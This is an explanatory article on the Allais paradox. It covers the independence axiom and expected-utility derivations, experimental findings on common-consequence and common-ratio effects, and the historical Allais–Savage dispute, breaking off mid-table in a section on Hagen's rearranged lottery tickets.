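# The Allais paradox and experimental violations of the independence axiom

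## The independence axiom and Allais's two counterexamples

The Allais paradox is a problem in decision theory, the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they cannot be sure of the result. It takes its name from the French economist Maurice Allais and consists of two choices between gambles, with prizes in francs. Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, asked for a choice between A and B:

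- **A:** 100 million for certain
- **B:** 500 million with probability 10%, 100 million with probability 89%, nothing with probability 1%

and then for a choice between C and D:

- **C:** 100 million with probability 11%, nothing with probability 89%
- **D:** 500 million with probability 10%, nothing with probability 90%

These were very large sums. At 350 francs to the dollar, the rate the American statistician Leonard Savage used, 100 million francs came to about $285,000 in 1952 dollars, and 500 million to about $1.4 million. Readers may want to answer both questions before reading on.

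Many people take A in the first choice and D in the second. A is a fortune for certain, while B carries a small chance of winning nothing. In the second choice, as Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko point out in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, C's 11% chance of winning looks much like D's 10%. D's prize, however, is five times as large. Yet nobody who follows expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, can strictly prefer both A and D. Knowing how many people choose this way does not settle whether they are making a mistake, and both questions depend on exactly what the two choices contradict.

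### What expected utility rules out

A lottery, in the sense that decision theorists give the word, is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. All four options above are lotteries, including A, which puts probability 1 on a single outcome. The theory assigns each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and ranks lotteries by their expected utility: the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a lottery P that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

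EU(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Utility need not be proportional to money. In millions of francs, the average payouts of the four lotteries are 100 for A, 139 for B, 11 for C and 50 for D, so a person who cared only about the average would take B and D. Someone for whom a first fortune matters far more than a second can reasonably take A, and the theory allows this. Suppose that u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.05. Then the expected utility is 1 for A and 0.995 for B. But the same values give 0.11 for C and 0.105 for D, so this cautious person should also take C.

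No other choice of utilities avoids the link. Keeping u(0) = 0, a preference for A over B means

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500).

A preference for D over C means

0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100).

The second inequality is the first one reversed, so no utility function satisfies both, however much risk aversion it represents. (Setting u(0) to zero loses no generality, because the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.) An expected-utility maximiser can choose A and C, or B and D. Choosing A and D, the Allais pattern, contradicts the theory. So does the reverse pattern, B and C, though it has attracted less attention.

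The derivation assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences. Mongin (2018) notes in *The Allais paradox*, a historical study, that Allais and his opponents both accepted this without discussion.

### Independence

The classic argument for ranking lotteries by a weighted sum comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few general conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Textbooks now use a version with three conditions. The first is that the agent can rank all lotteries without cycles. The second is that the ranking is continuous, meaning that if R lies between P and Q in preference, some mixture of P and Q is exactly as good as R. The third is the independence axiom.

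The axiom concerns mixtures. Let αP + (1 − α)R stand for a gamble that yields lottery P with probability α and lottery R otherwise. Independence holds that an agent who prefers P to Q also prefers P mixed with any third lottery R to Q mixed with R in the same proportion:

P ≻ Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R ≻ αQ + (1 − α)R, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent chooses between P and Q before a coin toss. On heads the agent gets the one chosen, and on tails the agent gets R either way. The choice makes no difference on tails, and the agent doesn't get R on heads, so the argument is that R should not affect the choice. Expected utility builds this in, because a mixture that gives P with probability α and R otherwise has expected utility αEU(P) + (1 − α)EU(R), and the R term stays the same if Q replaces P.

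Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list the independence axiom among their axioms. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, Jacob Marschak proposed it in 1950 and Paul Samuelson did so independently in 1952, the year Edmond Malinvaud showed that the original axioms already implied it. Some economists distrusted it from the start because it rules out "complementarity", the possibility that one part of a gamble makes another part more or less attractive.

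By itself the contradiction between A and D tells against expected utility as a whole. Tracing it to independence takes a further step, which Mongin reconstructs with an auxiliary lottery. Call it L: 500 million with probability 10/11, otherwise nothing. An 11% chance of playing L amounts to a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing, because 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01. All four options then break into an 11% part and an 89% part:

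| Option | With probability 11% | With probability 89% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | L | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | nothing |
| D | L | nothing |

Within each choice, the 89% column is the same for both options, so under independence it should not affect the preference. Both choices then reduce to comparing 100 million for certain with L. Under independence, a person who prefers A to B must prefer 100 million to L, and a person who prefers D to C must prefer the reverse. Nobody can strictly prefer each of two things to the other, so a person who prefers both A to B and D to C violates independence.

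The two choices differ only in their shared outcome, or common consequence, which drops from 100 million to nothing. Economists call the resulting pattern the common-consequence effect, a term that goes back to a 1979 paper by MacCrimmon and Larsson. In its general form, the effect does not require an option with a guaranteed payoff. The shared part can be any lottery, as long as the second choice replaces it with a worse one.

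Allais directed the example at "Savage's independence principle", which was not quite the right target. Savage's sure-thing principle is a counterpart of independence for states of the world, under which a choice between two options should not depend on the states in which they pay the same. Mongin stresses that the two conditions are not mathematically equivalent, although people on both sides of the early debate conflated them.

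### An assumption about two-stage lotteries

The table relies on an assumption that the first derivation did not need. Allais offered B as a single draw with three possible results. The table turns it into two draws, one to decide whether L is played and another to decide what L pays. Treating the two versions as the same option requires the reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that people value a two-stage lottery exactly as they value the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

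The formal theory automatically reduces a two-stage lottery to the probabilities of its final outcomes. Mongin illustrates this in the 2014 French version of the article. Let P yield x with probability ¼ and y with probability ¾, and let Q yield x with probability ¾ and y with probability ¼. A fair coin toss between P and Q then yields x and y with probability ½ each, and the notation does not show that there were two stages.

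People may care about the stages. Poker players enjoy successive rounds of betting and would not swap them for one equivalent draw, while an investor might well prefer the simpler form because it makes returns easier to judge. Others will multiply the probabilities incorrectly, or doubt that the two draws are independent. Mongin adds that the argument against independence needs people to see a simple lottery as a compound one, which seems harder than the reverse. Even rewriting A as "100 million with probability 11% and 100 million with probability 89%" may not be neutral. Allais never stated the assumption. He came closest when he remarked that some of the people who choose A and D know the probability calculus well.

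So a person who chooses A and D has departed from expected utility, but may have violated independence, reduction, or both. Most theorists blame independence, partly because theories that drop reduction are awkward to develop mathematically. The better reason, which Mongin also gives, is that violations of independence follow regular patterns that a theory can describe, whereas nobody had found comparable patterns in violations of reduction.

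### The common-ratio problem

Allais's second counterexample changes the probabilities in a different way. The version that most people now meet comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1979:

- **A:** 3,000 for certain
- **B:** 4,000 with probability 80%, otherwise nothing

and then

- **C:** 3,000 with probability 25%, otherwise nothing
- **D:** 4,000 with probability 20%, otherwise nothing

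The tempting choices are again A and D. The second choice divides both winning probabilities by four, from 100% to 25% and from 80% to 20%, so their ratio stays the same. With u(0) = 0, preferring A to B means u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000). Preferring D to C means 0.20u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

Independence applies more directly here than in the first problem. C is a 25% chance of getting A, and D is a 25% chance of getting B, with nothing as the shared third lottery. A person who passes the 25% stage faces the original choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. This argument also assumes reduction. The general form starts with a choice between a smaller prize with probability p and a larger prize with a lower probability q, then multiplies both probabilities by the same fraction.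 When people switch from the safer to the riskier option, economists call this the common-ratio effect.

Allais's own version, as economists usually state it, uses far more extreme numbers. The first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million. Multiplying both probabilities by 1/100 gives the second choice, between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. Choosing the sure 100 million and then the 0.98% chance requires u(100) to be both greater and less than 0.98u(500). Mongin describes the structure of the 1953 original as more complex than the common-ratio form, so it is safest to read this pair of choices as the core that later writers drew from it. Allais aimed his counterexample at Samuelson's "substitution principle", which comes close to the independence axiom as stated above.

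The probability triangle shows what the two problems share. Its horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst outcome, and its vertical axis gives the probability of the best. In Allais's first problem, A lies at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). The lines from A to B and from C to D have the same length and slope. In the 3,000 and 4,000 problem, the second line is a quarter as long as the first, but the slopes still match. Indifference curves join lotteries that an agent rates equally. For an expected-utility maximiser, they are straight and parallel, so if they are steeper than the line from A to B, the agent prefers both A to B and C to D. The Allais pattern needs curves that are steep near A and flatter near C and D, which Blavatskyy and colleagues call fanning out.

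### A rule that permits the pattern

Someone who chooses A and D need not be choosing at random. Suppose a person values money at face value but replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), raising small probabilities and lowering large ones. According to *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, this is the most common explanation of the paradox, and Kahneman and Tversky built it into the original form of their prospect theory. Let certainty keep its full weight of 1 and take, purely for illustration, w(0.8) = 0.70, w(0.25) = 0.30 and w(0.2) = 0.26. The 3,000 and 4,000 problem then comes out as follows:

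| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B | 0.70 × 4,000 | 2,800 |
| C | 0.30 × 3,000 | 900 |
| D | 0.26 × 4,000 | 1,040 |

The person chooses A and D. Going from certainty to 80% cuts the weight by 30%, which is too much for the larger prize to offset. Going from 25% to 20% cuts the probability by the same proportion but lowers the weight by only about 13%.

Weighting each probability separately can give a worse lottery a higher value than a better one. Let w(0.1) = 0.17 and consider a lottery that pays 4,000 with probability 10% and 3,900 with probability 10%. Its value is 0.17 × 4,000 + 0.17 × 3,900 = 1,343, compared with 1,040 for option D, although D gives the same chance of winning and never a smaller prize. The economist John Quiggin fixed this in 1982 with rank-dependent utility, which applies the weights to the probability of getting *at least*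 a given amount. The inferior lottery then has a value of 0.26 × 3,900 + 0.17 × 100 = 1,031, just below D, and the four values in the table are unchanged.

The repaired rule also accounts for Allais's first problem, provided that utility flattens out for large sums. Let 100 million francs have a utility of 1 and 500 million a utility of 1.2, and add the weights w(0.11) = 0.18 and w(0.99) = 0.95. Option B offers a 99% chance of at least 100 million and a 10% chance of the further 0.2 in utility, so it scores 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.984, against 1 for A. C scores 0.18 and D scores 0.17 × 1.2 = 0.204, so A ranks above B and D above C. In both choices, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. This reduces the weight by 0.05 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but by 0.01 when it falls from 11% to 10%. Under expected utility, the reduction is 0.01 in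 both cases.

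## How often people violate the axiom in experiments

Most experiments on the paradox derive from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. The paper included the 3,000 and 4,000 problem and a milder version of Allais's first problem, with prizes in Israeli pounds. A typical Israeli family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

- **A:** 2,400 for certain
- **B:** 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66%, nothing with probability 1%

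and then

- **C:** 2,400 with probability 34%, nothing with probability 66%
- **D:** 2,500 with probability 33%, nothing with probability 67%

Kahneman and Tversky reported that, of about 70 people, 82% chose A, 83% chose D and 61% chose both. The three figures cannot all be right, because the first two imply that at least 65% chose both. When Blavatskyy and colleagues reconstructed the counts, they got minus three people for the reverse pattern and suspected a rounding or reporting error. Whichever figure is wrong, a clear majority showed the Allais pattern. In the 3,000 and 4,000 problem, 80% chose A and 65% chose D, so at least 45% must have chosen both.

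Kahneman and Tversky used hypothetical questions, on the grounds that people often know how they would act in a real choice and have no particular reason to hide it. They explained the results by the certainty effect, the extra weight that people give to an outcome because it is certain. But certainty cannot fully explain the violations, because they also occurred when neither option was a sure thing. In another of their problems, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The broader idea of probability weighting is also needed to explain these choices.

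### Two large replications

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of the 1979 questions, after converting the prizes into current local money. Both problems produced the expected shift towards the riskier option in every country, but most results were weaker than the originals. In the second choice of the 3,000 and 4,000 problem, the pooled sample split almost evenly between C and D, whereas 65% had chosen D in 1979. The shift still occurred because a clear majority still chose the sure 3,000 in the first choice.

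These stakes were hypothetical too. The economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested whether that matters in a 2012 study that used Allais's own problem. They questioned a representative sample of the Dutch population and a smaller group of students in a laboratory. Some participants considered prizes in the millions, with a top prize worth about $5.7 million in 2010 dollars. For others the top prize was worth about $28, either imaginary or real. Blavatskyy and colleagues list these rates:

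| Group | Prizes | Participants | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population | Large, hypothetical | 401 | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch population | Small, hypothetical | 501 | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Dutch population | Small, real | 524 | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Students | Large, hypothetical | 70 | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Students | Small, hypothetical | 79 | 5.1% | 0% |
| Students | Small, real | 74 | 6.8% | 1.4% |

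The violation rate depended heavily on the size of the prizes and very little on whether they were paid out. Huck and Müller thought much of the difference between large and small prizes arose because people were unfamiliar with sums in the millions. They could not offer real prizes that large, so the experiment does not show how people would choose if they could actually win millions. The students also violated expected utility much less often than the general population did, which is a problem for a literature that relies so heavily on students.

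Researchers usually say they have found the paradox when significantly more people show the Allais pattern than its reverse. That comparison is a poor measure of how common violations are. Among the students playing for small real prizes, five showed the Allais pattern, one showed the reverse, and the other 68 chose consistently with expected utility.

### When the effects appear and when they reverse

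Blavatskyy and colleagues pooled the data from 29 studies of the common-consequence effect, and in 2023 the same three economists did the same for 39 articles on the common-ratio effect. They compared the numbers of Allais and reverse patterns in each experimental design:

| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 81 | 143 |
| Observations | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Standard effect | 46.9% | 59.4% |
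| No effect | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Reverse effect | 19.8% | 10.5% |

The common-consequence effect, the best-known form of the paradox, appeared in fewer than half of the designs. Whether it appears depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the choices.

How the choices are presented greatly affects how often people violate the axiom. In 1989 John Conlisk gave 236 students a standard version with hypothetical prizes of $1 million and $5 million, and 43.6% showed the Allais pattern while 6.8% showed the reverse. When another 212 students saw the same prizes and final probabilities presented in three steps, 10.8% showed the Allais pattern and 17.0% showed the reverse. People who reduced compound lotteries to their final probabilities would have answered both versions alike. In common-ratio experiments, presenting the options as simple lotteries instead of compound ones also raises the share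 of Allais patterns by about 21 percentage points.

Both effects are also more likely when the middle prize is close to the top prize, as with 2,400 and 2,500. The sure option is then more tempting, because there is little more to gain by gambling. In a 2002 experiment by Fan with small real payments, the Allais pattern was more common than the reverse pattern (27.2% versus 10.4%) when the middle prize was 90% of the top one. When the middle prize was 20% of the top one, the Allais pattern was slightly less common than the reverse (4.0% versus 7.4%).

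The common-consequence effect tends to reverse when the risky option divides probability evenly between the best and worst outcomes. Allais's option B takes 11 percentage points from the middle prize, adding ten to the chance of the top prize and one to the chance of winning nothing. Starmer's 1992 experiment added ten points to each, so C offered a 20% chance of the middle prize and D a 10% chance of the top one. These chances look less alike than Allais's 11% and 10%, and more people chose the safer option. In Starmer's experiment, 27.4% showed the reverse pattern and 8.9% the Allais pattern.

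The common-ratio effect depends most on the fraction that scales down the probabilities. Each reduction of 0.1 in that fraction raises the frequency of the Allais pattern by about five percentage points.

The effect of real money is harder to isolate. Across the common-consequence experiments, the Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the prizes were hypothetical, but the reverse was slightly more common when they were real. The real-money experiments did not pay millions, however, and many of them also split the probabilities evenly, so the pooled comparison mixes several causes. Huck and Müller's controlled comparison is the better guide to the effect of paying people.

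### The noise objection

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. This inconsistency, which economists call choice noise, can produce a common-ratio effect among people whose underlying preferences obey expected utility.

Take an expected-utility maximiser who values A one unit above B. C and D are 25% chances of A and B, so this person values C above D by only 0.25. Now add random error with a logistic distribution and a scale of 0.5 to each comparison. The probability of choosing A is

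1 / (1 + e^(−1/0.5)) ≈ 88%,

and the probability of choosing C is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.25/0.5)) ≈ 62%.

If the errors in the two choices are independent, the person chooses A and D with probability 0.88 × 0.38, or about 33%, and B and C with probability 0.12 × 0.62, or about 7%. A group of such people would show a strong common-ratio effect, although none of their preferences violates independence. Someone who values B one unit above A would instead show the reverse pattern 33% of the time and the Allais pattern 7% of the time. Experimenters have mostly chosen prizes that lead a majority to take A, so this kind of noise would usually favour the standard effect.

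The objection is weaker against the common-consequence effect, where the gap in expected utility is the same in both choices because only the shared outcome changes. Equal noise in the two choices would make the Allais pattern and its reverse equally common, so noise can explain why one is consistently more common only if the noise differs between the choices.

Where the noise enters also matters. The calculation above adds an error to the value of each whole lottery. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prefer a model in which a person's utility for money fluctuates. At any moment the person's preferences still obey expected utility, so dividing both winning probabilities by four cannot change the ranking. Such a person would choose A exactly as often as C, and the usual comparison would be fair. Researchers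 cannot distinguish these two kinds of noise if they ask each question only once.

### Valuations, majorities and response times

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the problem by asking participants to state amounts of money instead of making choices. A participant might state the sure sum they consider as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then the sum that would make a 25% chance of winning it as good as a 20% chance of $30. An expected-utility maximiser should name the same sum both times. Someone with a true common-ratio preference should name a larger sum in the scaled-down task, where the riskier option has become relatively more attractive. Errors in the stated sums cancel across many answers if they average zero.

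McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants. They also gave the same people ordinary paired choices and showed how noise could produce the common-ratio effect in people without that preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that errors that average out in utility need not average out in money. Suppose the utility of a sum is its square root and a gamble is worth four units, the same as $16 for certain. Errors of half a unit in either direction produce answers of $12.25 and $20.25, which average $16.25. The scaled-down task makes all the utilities a quarter as large, so the same error is four times as large relative to them. The answers become $4 and $36, which average $20, so an expected-utility maximiser appears to have a common-ratio preference. Other error sizes would push the averages in the opposite direction and could hide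 a real preference. McGranaghan and colleagues recognised this weakness and also used a sign test, which depends only on which of the two sums is larger. This avoids the problem with averages, but it can still mislead if a person's errors in the two tasks are related.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to keep the choices and use a stricter criterion. Under their strong paired-choice test, a common-ratio effect counts only if the majority choice reverses from A to D. The noisy person described above fails this test because they are still more likely to choose C, with a probability of 62%. A was more popular than C in 79% of the 143 designs from the 2023 reanalysis, but only 41% of the designs passed the strong test, and 7% showed a majority reversal in the opposite direction. In McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 choice data, each kind of reversal appeared in 10% of cases.

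The low 10% figure is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who follows prospect theory across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and only 10.5% of the combinations produced the common-ratio reversal. In most of the others, one option was so much better that scaling down the probabilities didn't change the choice. The equal number of opposite reversals is stronger evidence against the effect, because the simulation produced none.

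A majority reversal can still arise in a group of expected-utility maximisers. Suppose two thirds of them prefer A and C and the rest prefer B and D. If nobody errs in the first choice, but those who prefer C pick at random in the second, two thirds of the group choose A and only one third choose C. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that errors can be this uneven, but argue that a test that allows for them can hardly ever reject expected utility. In 10,000 simulated samples of people who followed prospect theory, such a test detected the violation three times, while the strong test detected it 9,727 times.

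Asking the same people many times answers the objection more directly. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make every choice 11 times for real money, and recorded how long each decision took. Every student was inconsistent at least once. The method relies on the well-established finding that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The researchers infer that a student prefers A to B only if, for every time limit, the student chose A within that limit at least as often as B. Otherwise they draw no conclusion. When the condition holds, any model in a wide class that fits both the choices and the decision times must rank A above B, whatever the shape of the noise.

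The condition held for almost 90% of the pairs. In all three common-ratio problems, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a large shift toward the risky option. Between 9% and 14% of students preferred it when the alternative was certain, and 52% to 65% did after the probabilities were scaled down. The common-consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two of the three problems, where the share preferring the risky option rose from about 35% to just over 52%. In the other, the shares were 33% and 31%.

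This is strong evidence that noise does not account for the whole common-ratio effect. However, it comes from one group of students and only six problems, one of which used the same 80%, 25% and 20% chances as Kahneman and Tversky. Testing how far the effects extend beyond such familiar numbers requires a different kind of experiment.

### Beyond the classic numbers

Earlier experiments covered little of the possible range of probabilities. Of the 143 common-ratio designs, 48 used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 34 of the 81 common-consequence designs used Allais's. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared how common the Allais pattern and its reverse were in these designs and in the rest. In the common-ratio designs, the Allais pattern was more common than its reverse by an average of 30 percentage points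 at Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and 19 points at other probabilities. In the common-consequence designs, it was more common by an average of 17 points at Allais's probabilities but less common by 3 points at others.

They then ran an experiment with 2,102 online participants and 20 combinations of two parameters. One is p, the probability of the larger prize in the original risky option. The other is r, the fraction that scales the probabilities down. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, for example, participants compared:

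- $27 for certain with a 90% chance of $35 (A and B)
- $27 for certain with a gamble that pays $35 with probability 9% and $27 with probability 90% (A and a new option, B′)
- a 10% chance of $27 with a 9% chance of $35 (C and D)

The A–B and C–D comparisons form a common-ratio problem, and the A–B′ and C–D comparisons form a common-consequence problem. B′ is a mixture that gives A with 90% probability and B with 10%, so people's choices between A and B′ also show whether they like such mixtures.

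Participants mainly stated how large the top prize would have to be to make the two options in a comparison equally good. Suppose someone needs a top prize of $40 to take the risk in B, $33 in B′ and $36 in D. Needing $4 less in D than in B is a common-ratio preference, while needing $3 more in D than in B′ is a reverse common-consequence preference. The $7 gap between B and B′ measures the attraction of the mixture.

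These amounts are invented, but they follow the pattern that McGranaghan and colleagues found in the average answers across much of the range. The common-ratio preference grew as r fell and vanished at the two highest values of r. The common-consequence preference depended mainly on p. It was small and positive when p was high, and strongly reversed when p was low. Both effects took their standard form near the classic numbers. Participants' choices showed the same patterns as their valuations, with more noise.

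The same five economists, again using valuations, this time found a common-ratio preference, so their 2024 result cannot show that the preference is absent everywhere. The new average does not describe everyone. The most common individual pattern combined a common-ratio preference, a reverse common-consequence preference and a liking for mixtures, but it made up only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in valuations to real differences in preference and the rest to noise.

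These results contradict expected utility, which predicts that the three required prizes will be equal. They also contradict the leading alternatives in their usual forms. Both the original prospect theory and the later cumulative version, which uses rank-dependent weights, predict the standard common-ratio and common-consequence effects throughout the range. So do theories in which people dislike falling short of what they expected, including David Bell's and Faruk Gul's models of disappointment aversion and Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's model of loss aversion. Even with unusual settings of their main parameters, none of these models produces the combination that McGranaghan and colleagues found most often. McGranaghan and colleagues propose a replacement in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings, but they built it to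 fit these data and it still needs independent tests.

All of these problems lie towards one side of the probability triangle, where the best outcome is fairly unlikely in the scaled-down choice. In March 2026, Berman, O'Donoghue and Sprenger registered *Expanding Common-Ratio and Common-Consequence Comparisons*, a follow-up that also covers the upper-left part, where the best outcome is likely and the worst is not. Theories that agree about Allais's original problems sometimes make opposite predictions there. The researchers planned to recruit 2,000 people in April and collect 40,000 valuations and 40,000 choices at 25 combinations of parameters.

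## Allais, Savage and whether the choices are a mistake

Defenders of expected utility can reply that people who violate it are choosing badly, however common the violations are. Allais anticipated this defence and devised his problems to show that a rational person could choose A and D. He regarded it as already settled that ordinary people did not follow the theory.

### The Paris conference

The dispute reached its peak at a conference on risk in Paris from 12 to 17 May 1952. Nearly all the American participants, including Savage, Samuelson, Marschak and the economist Milton Friedman, defended expected utility. Their main opponents were Allais and two other French engineers turned economists, Pierre Massé and Georges Morlat.

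According to Mongin, who studied the proceedings, only Friedman made a sustained case that the theory describes behaviour. Marschak thought it "too rigid" for that purpose. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of what real people do, and defended only its "normative interest". Savage presented his axioms as principles that nobody would want to break deliberately. Allais replied that the only question left was whether a rational man should follow the theory.

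The proceedings do not mention the Allais paradox, but they do contain an example from Morlat with the same structure:

- **A:** death by guillotine with probability 1%, 1,000 francs with probability 49%, 2,000 francs with probability 50%
- **B:** death with probability 2%, 1,000 francs with probability 48%, 1 million francs with probability 50%

and then

- **C:** death with probability 49%, 1,000 francs with probability 1%, 2,000 francs with probability 50%
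- **D:** death with probability 50%, 1 million francs with probability 50%

The two choices differ only in a 48% chance common to both options, which yields 1,000 francs in the first choice and death in the second. In both choices, trying for the million adds one percentage point to the risk of death. That seems a lot when the risk is 1% and very little when it is already 49%. Morlat said that many people he considered reasonable chose A and D, and that he did not find this unreasonable.

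### Allais's argument

Allais's 1953 article makes its case in four steps, which Mongin sets out as follows:

1. Expected utility does not describe how real people choose, and both sides accept this.
2. What remains is whether it describes a rational person. Deriving it from axioms cannot settle this, because the same question arises about the axioms.
3. An abstract definition of rationality is too weak to yield expected utility. For Allais, a rational person ranks options consistently and uses objective probabilities where they exist. Such a person also never gives up a lottery for one with a worse chance of reaching some amounts and no better chance of reaching any.
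4. The other approach is to find people whom everyone considers rational and see how they choose. Allais called this the "experimental definition of rationality", and he used the paradox to argue that such people can choose A and D.

He gave two reasons why they might. The first is that a prudent person values certainty and may not want to risk the fortune that A guarantees. The second choice offers no guarantee, so the same person may go by the average payout and take D.

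The second reason is the complementarity that independence rules out. The value of an 11% chance of 100 million francs depends on whether the other 89% also pays 100 million, as in A, or pays nothing, as in C. This reason is more general because it also covers cases like Morlat's, in which no option is certain. Samuelson had already argued against it in Paris, using a gamble in stages much like the coin toss that illustrated independence above. Several of Allais's later writings omit complementarity.

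Mongin distinguishes a weak conclusion, that a rational person may choose A and D, from a strong one, that some rational people must. Allais's two reasons support only the weak conclusion. They are like a taste for caution, which consistency neither requires nor forbids. But the weak conclusion was enough to answer Samuelson, who had claimed that the axioms followed from the idea of rationality. Allais was also tempted by the strong conclusion, and wrote that obeying independence could be "entirely irrational" for a very prudent person. To establish that, he would have had to find people who chose A and D because they followed a general rule that ruled out the alternatives and were prepared to defend it.

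### The 1952 questionnaire

Later in 1952, Allais tried to find out how rational people choose. He posted a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his seminar in Paris. He analysed 101 of the replies, although the figures he gave for the two groups, 53 and 49, add up to 102. In the main problem, 46% violated expected utility. He did not publish this result until 1979, when he reported it and the results for his other counterexamples in about a dozen lines of a note.

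The questionnaire is weak evidence even for its time. Most of it was meant to measure how strongly people felt about different sums, with questions such as whether their preference for inheriting 10 million over nothing was stronger than their preference for 150 million over 10 million. The two groups did not answer exactly the same questions, and Allais had no rigorous method of selecting respondents. He mostly approached decision theorists and students at an elite engineering school because he assumed they were rational. More than half of them chose consistently with expected utility, so even if they were all rational, the result could show at most that some rational people violate it.

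### Savage's reply

Savage was one of those people. He described his own reaction in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), in a passage that Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine step by step. Savage changed the prizes to $500,000 and $2.5 million and kept Allais's probabilities. He wrote that he had "immediately expressed preference" for A and for D, and that he still felt an "intuitive attraction" to both. He then imagined a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets:

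| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The table divides the options by ticket into the same 11% and 89% parts as before. Savage ignored tickets 12–100, which pay the same within each choice. On the other 11, both choices depend on whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he would rather have the gift, so he chose A and C.

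This reasoning uses the sure-thing principle. Savage illustrated it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing the winner. Savage considered this statement too loose for a formal theory and turned it into an axiom about states in which two options give the same outcome. Many later writers call that axiom the sure-thing principle.

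Savage reported his first choices, his reversal and his reasons for it in his own book. In the notes to *Allais's Paradox*, a reprint of the passage, he credits Allais with the example and mentions Morlat's earlier one. The story that Allais sprang the questions on him during a lunch break comes from later historical accounts. Mongin, more cautiously, writes that Allais presented "one or several" problems at a meeting on the fringes of the conference. The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) adds dialogue in which Savage gives the matter "a little thought" and replies, "Oh. You're right. I made a mistake." Savage's book contains no such exchange. He wrote only that he had "since" accepted another way of looking at the choices.

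Savage said that in reversing his second choice he had "corrected an error". He conceded that in one important sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but thought that in a subtler sense they could be. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio, bringing the total to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and realises that wanting the radio was an error. Savage thought that preferring D to C in Allais's problem was an error in the same sense.

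The example shows how someone can reject a preference after looking at a choice differently, but not why the second view should be the right one. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, $93.85 feels small beside the price of a car but large by itself. Similarly, raising the chance of winning nothing from 89% to 90% feels minor, while raising it from zero to 1% feels serious. People may be too careless about small differences between large numbers, or they may make too much of small numbers by themselves.

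### Rearranging the tickets

In 1972 Ole Hagen, who later edited a book on the paradox with Allais, found a gap in Savage's reply. Allais's problem specifies the probability of each prize but not which tickets win it. D's ten winning tickets could just as well be 91–100:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
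| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2,500,000 |

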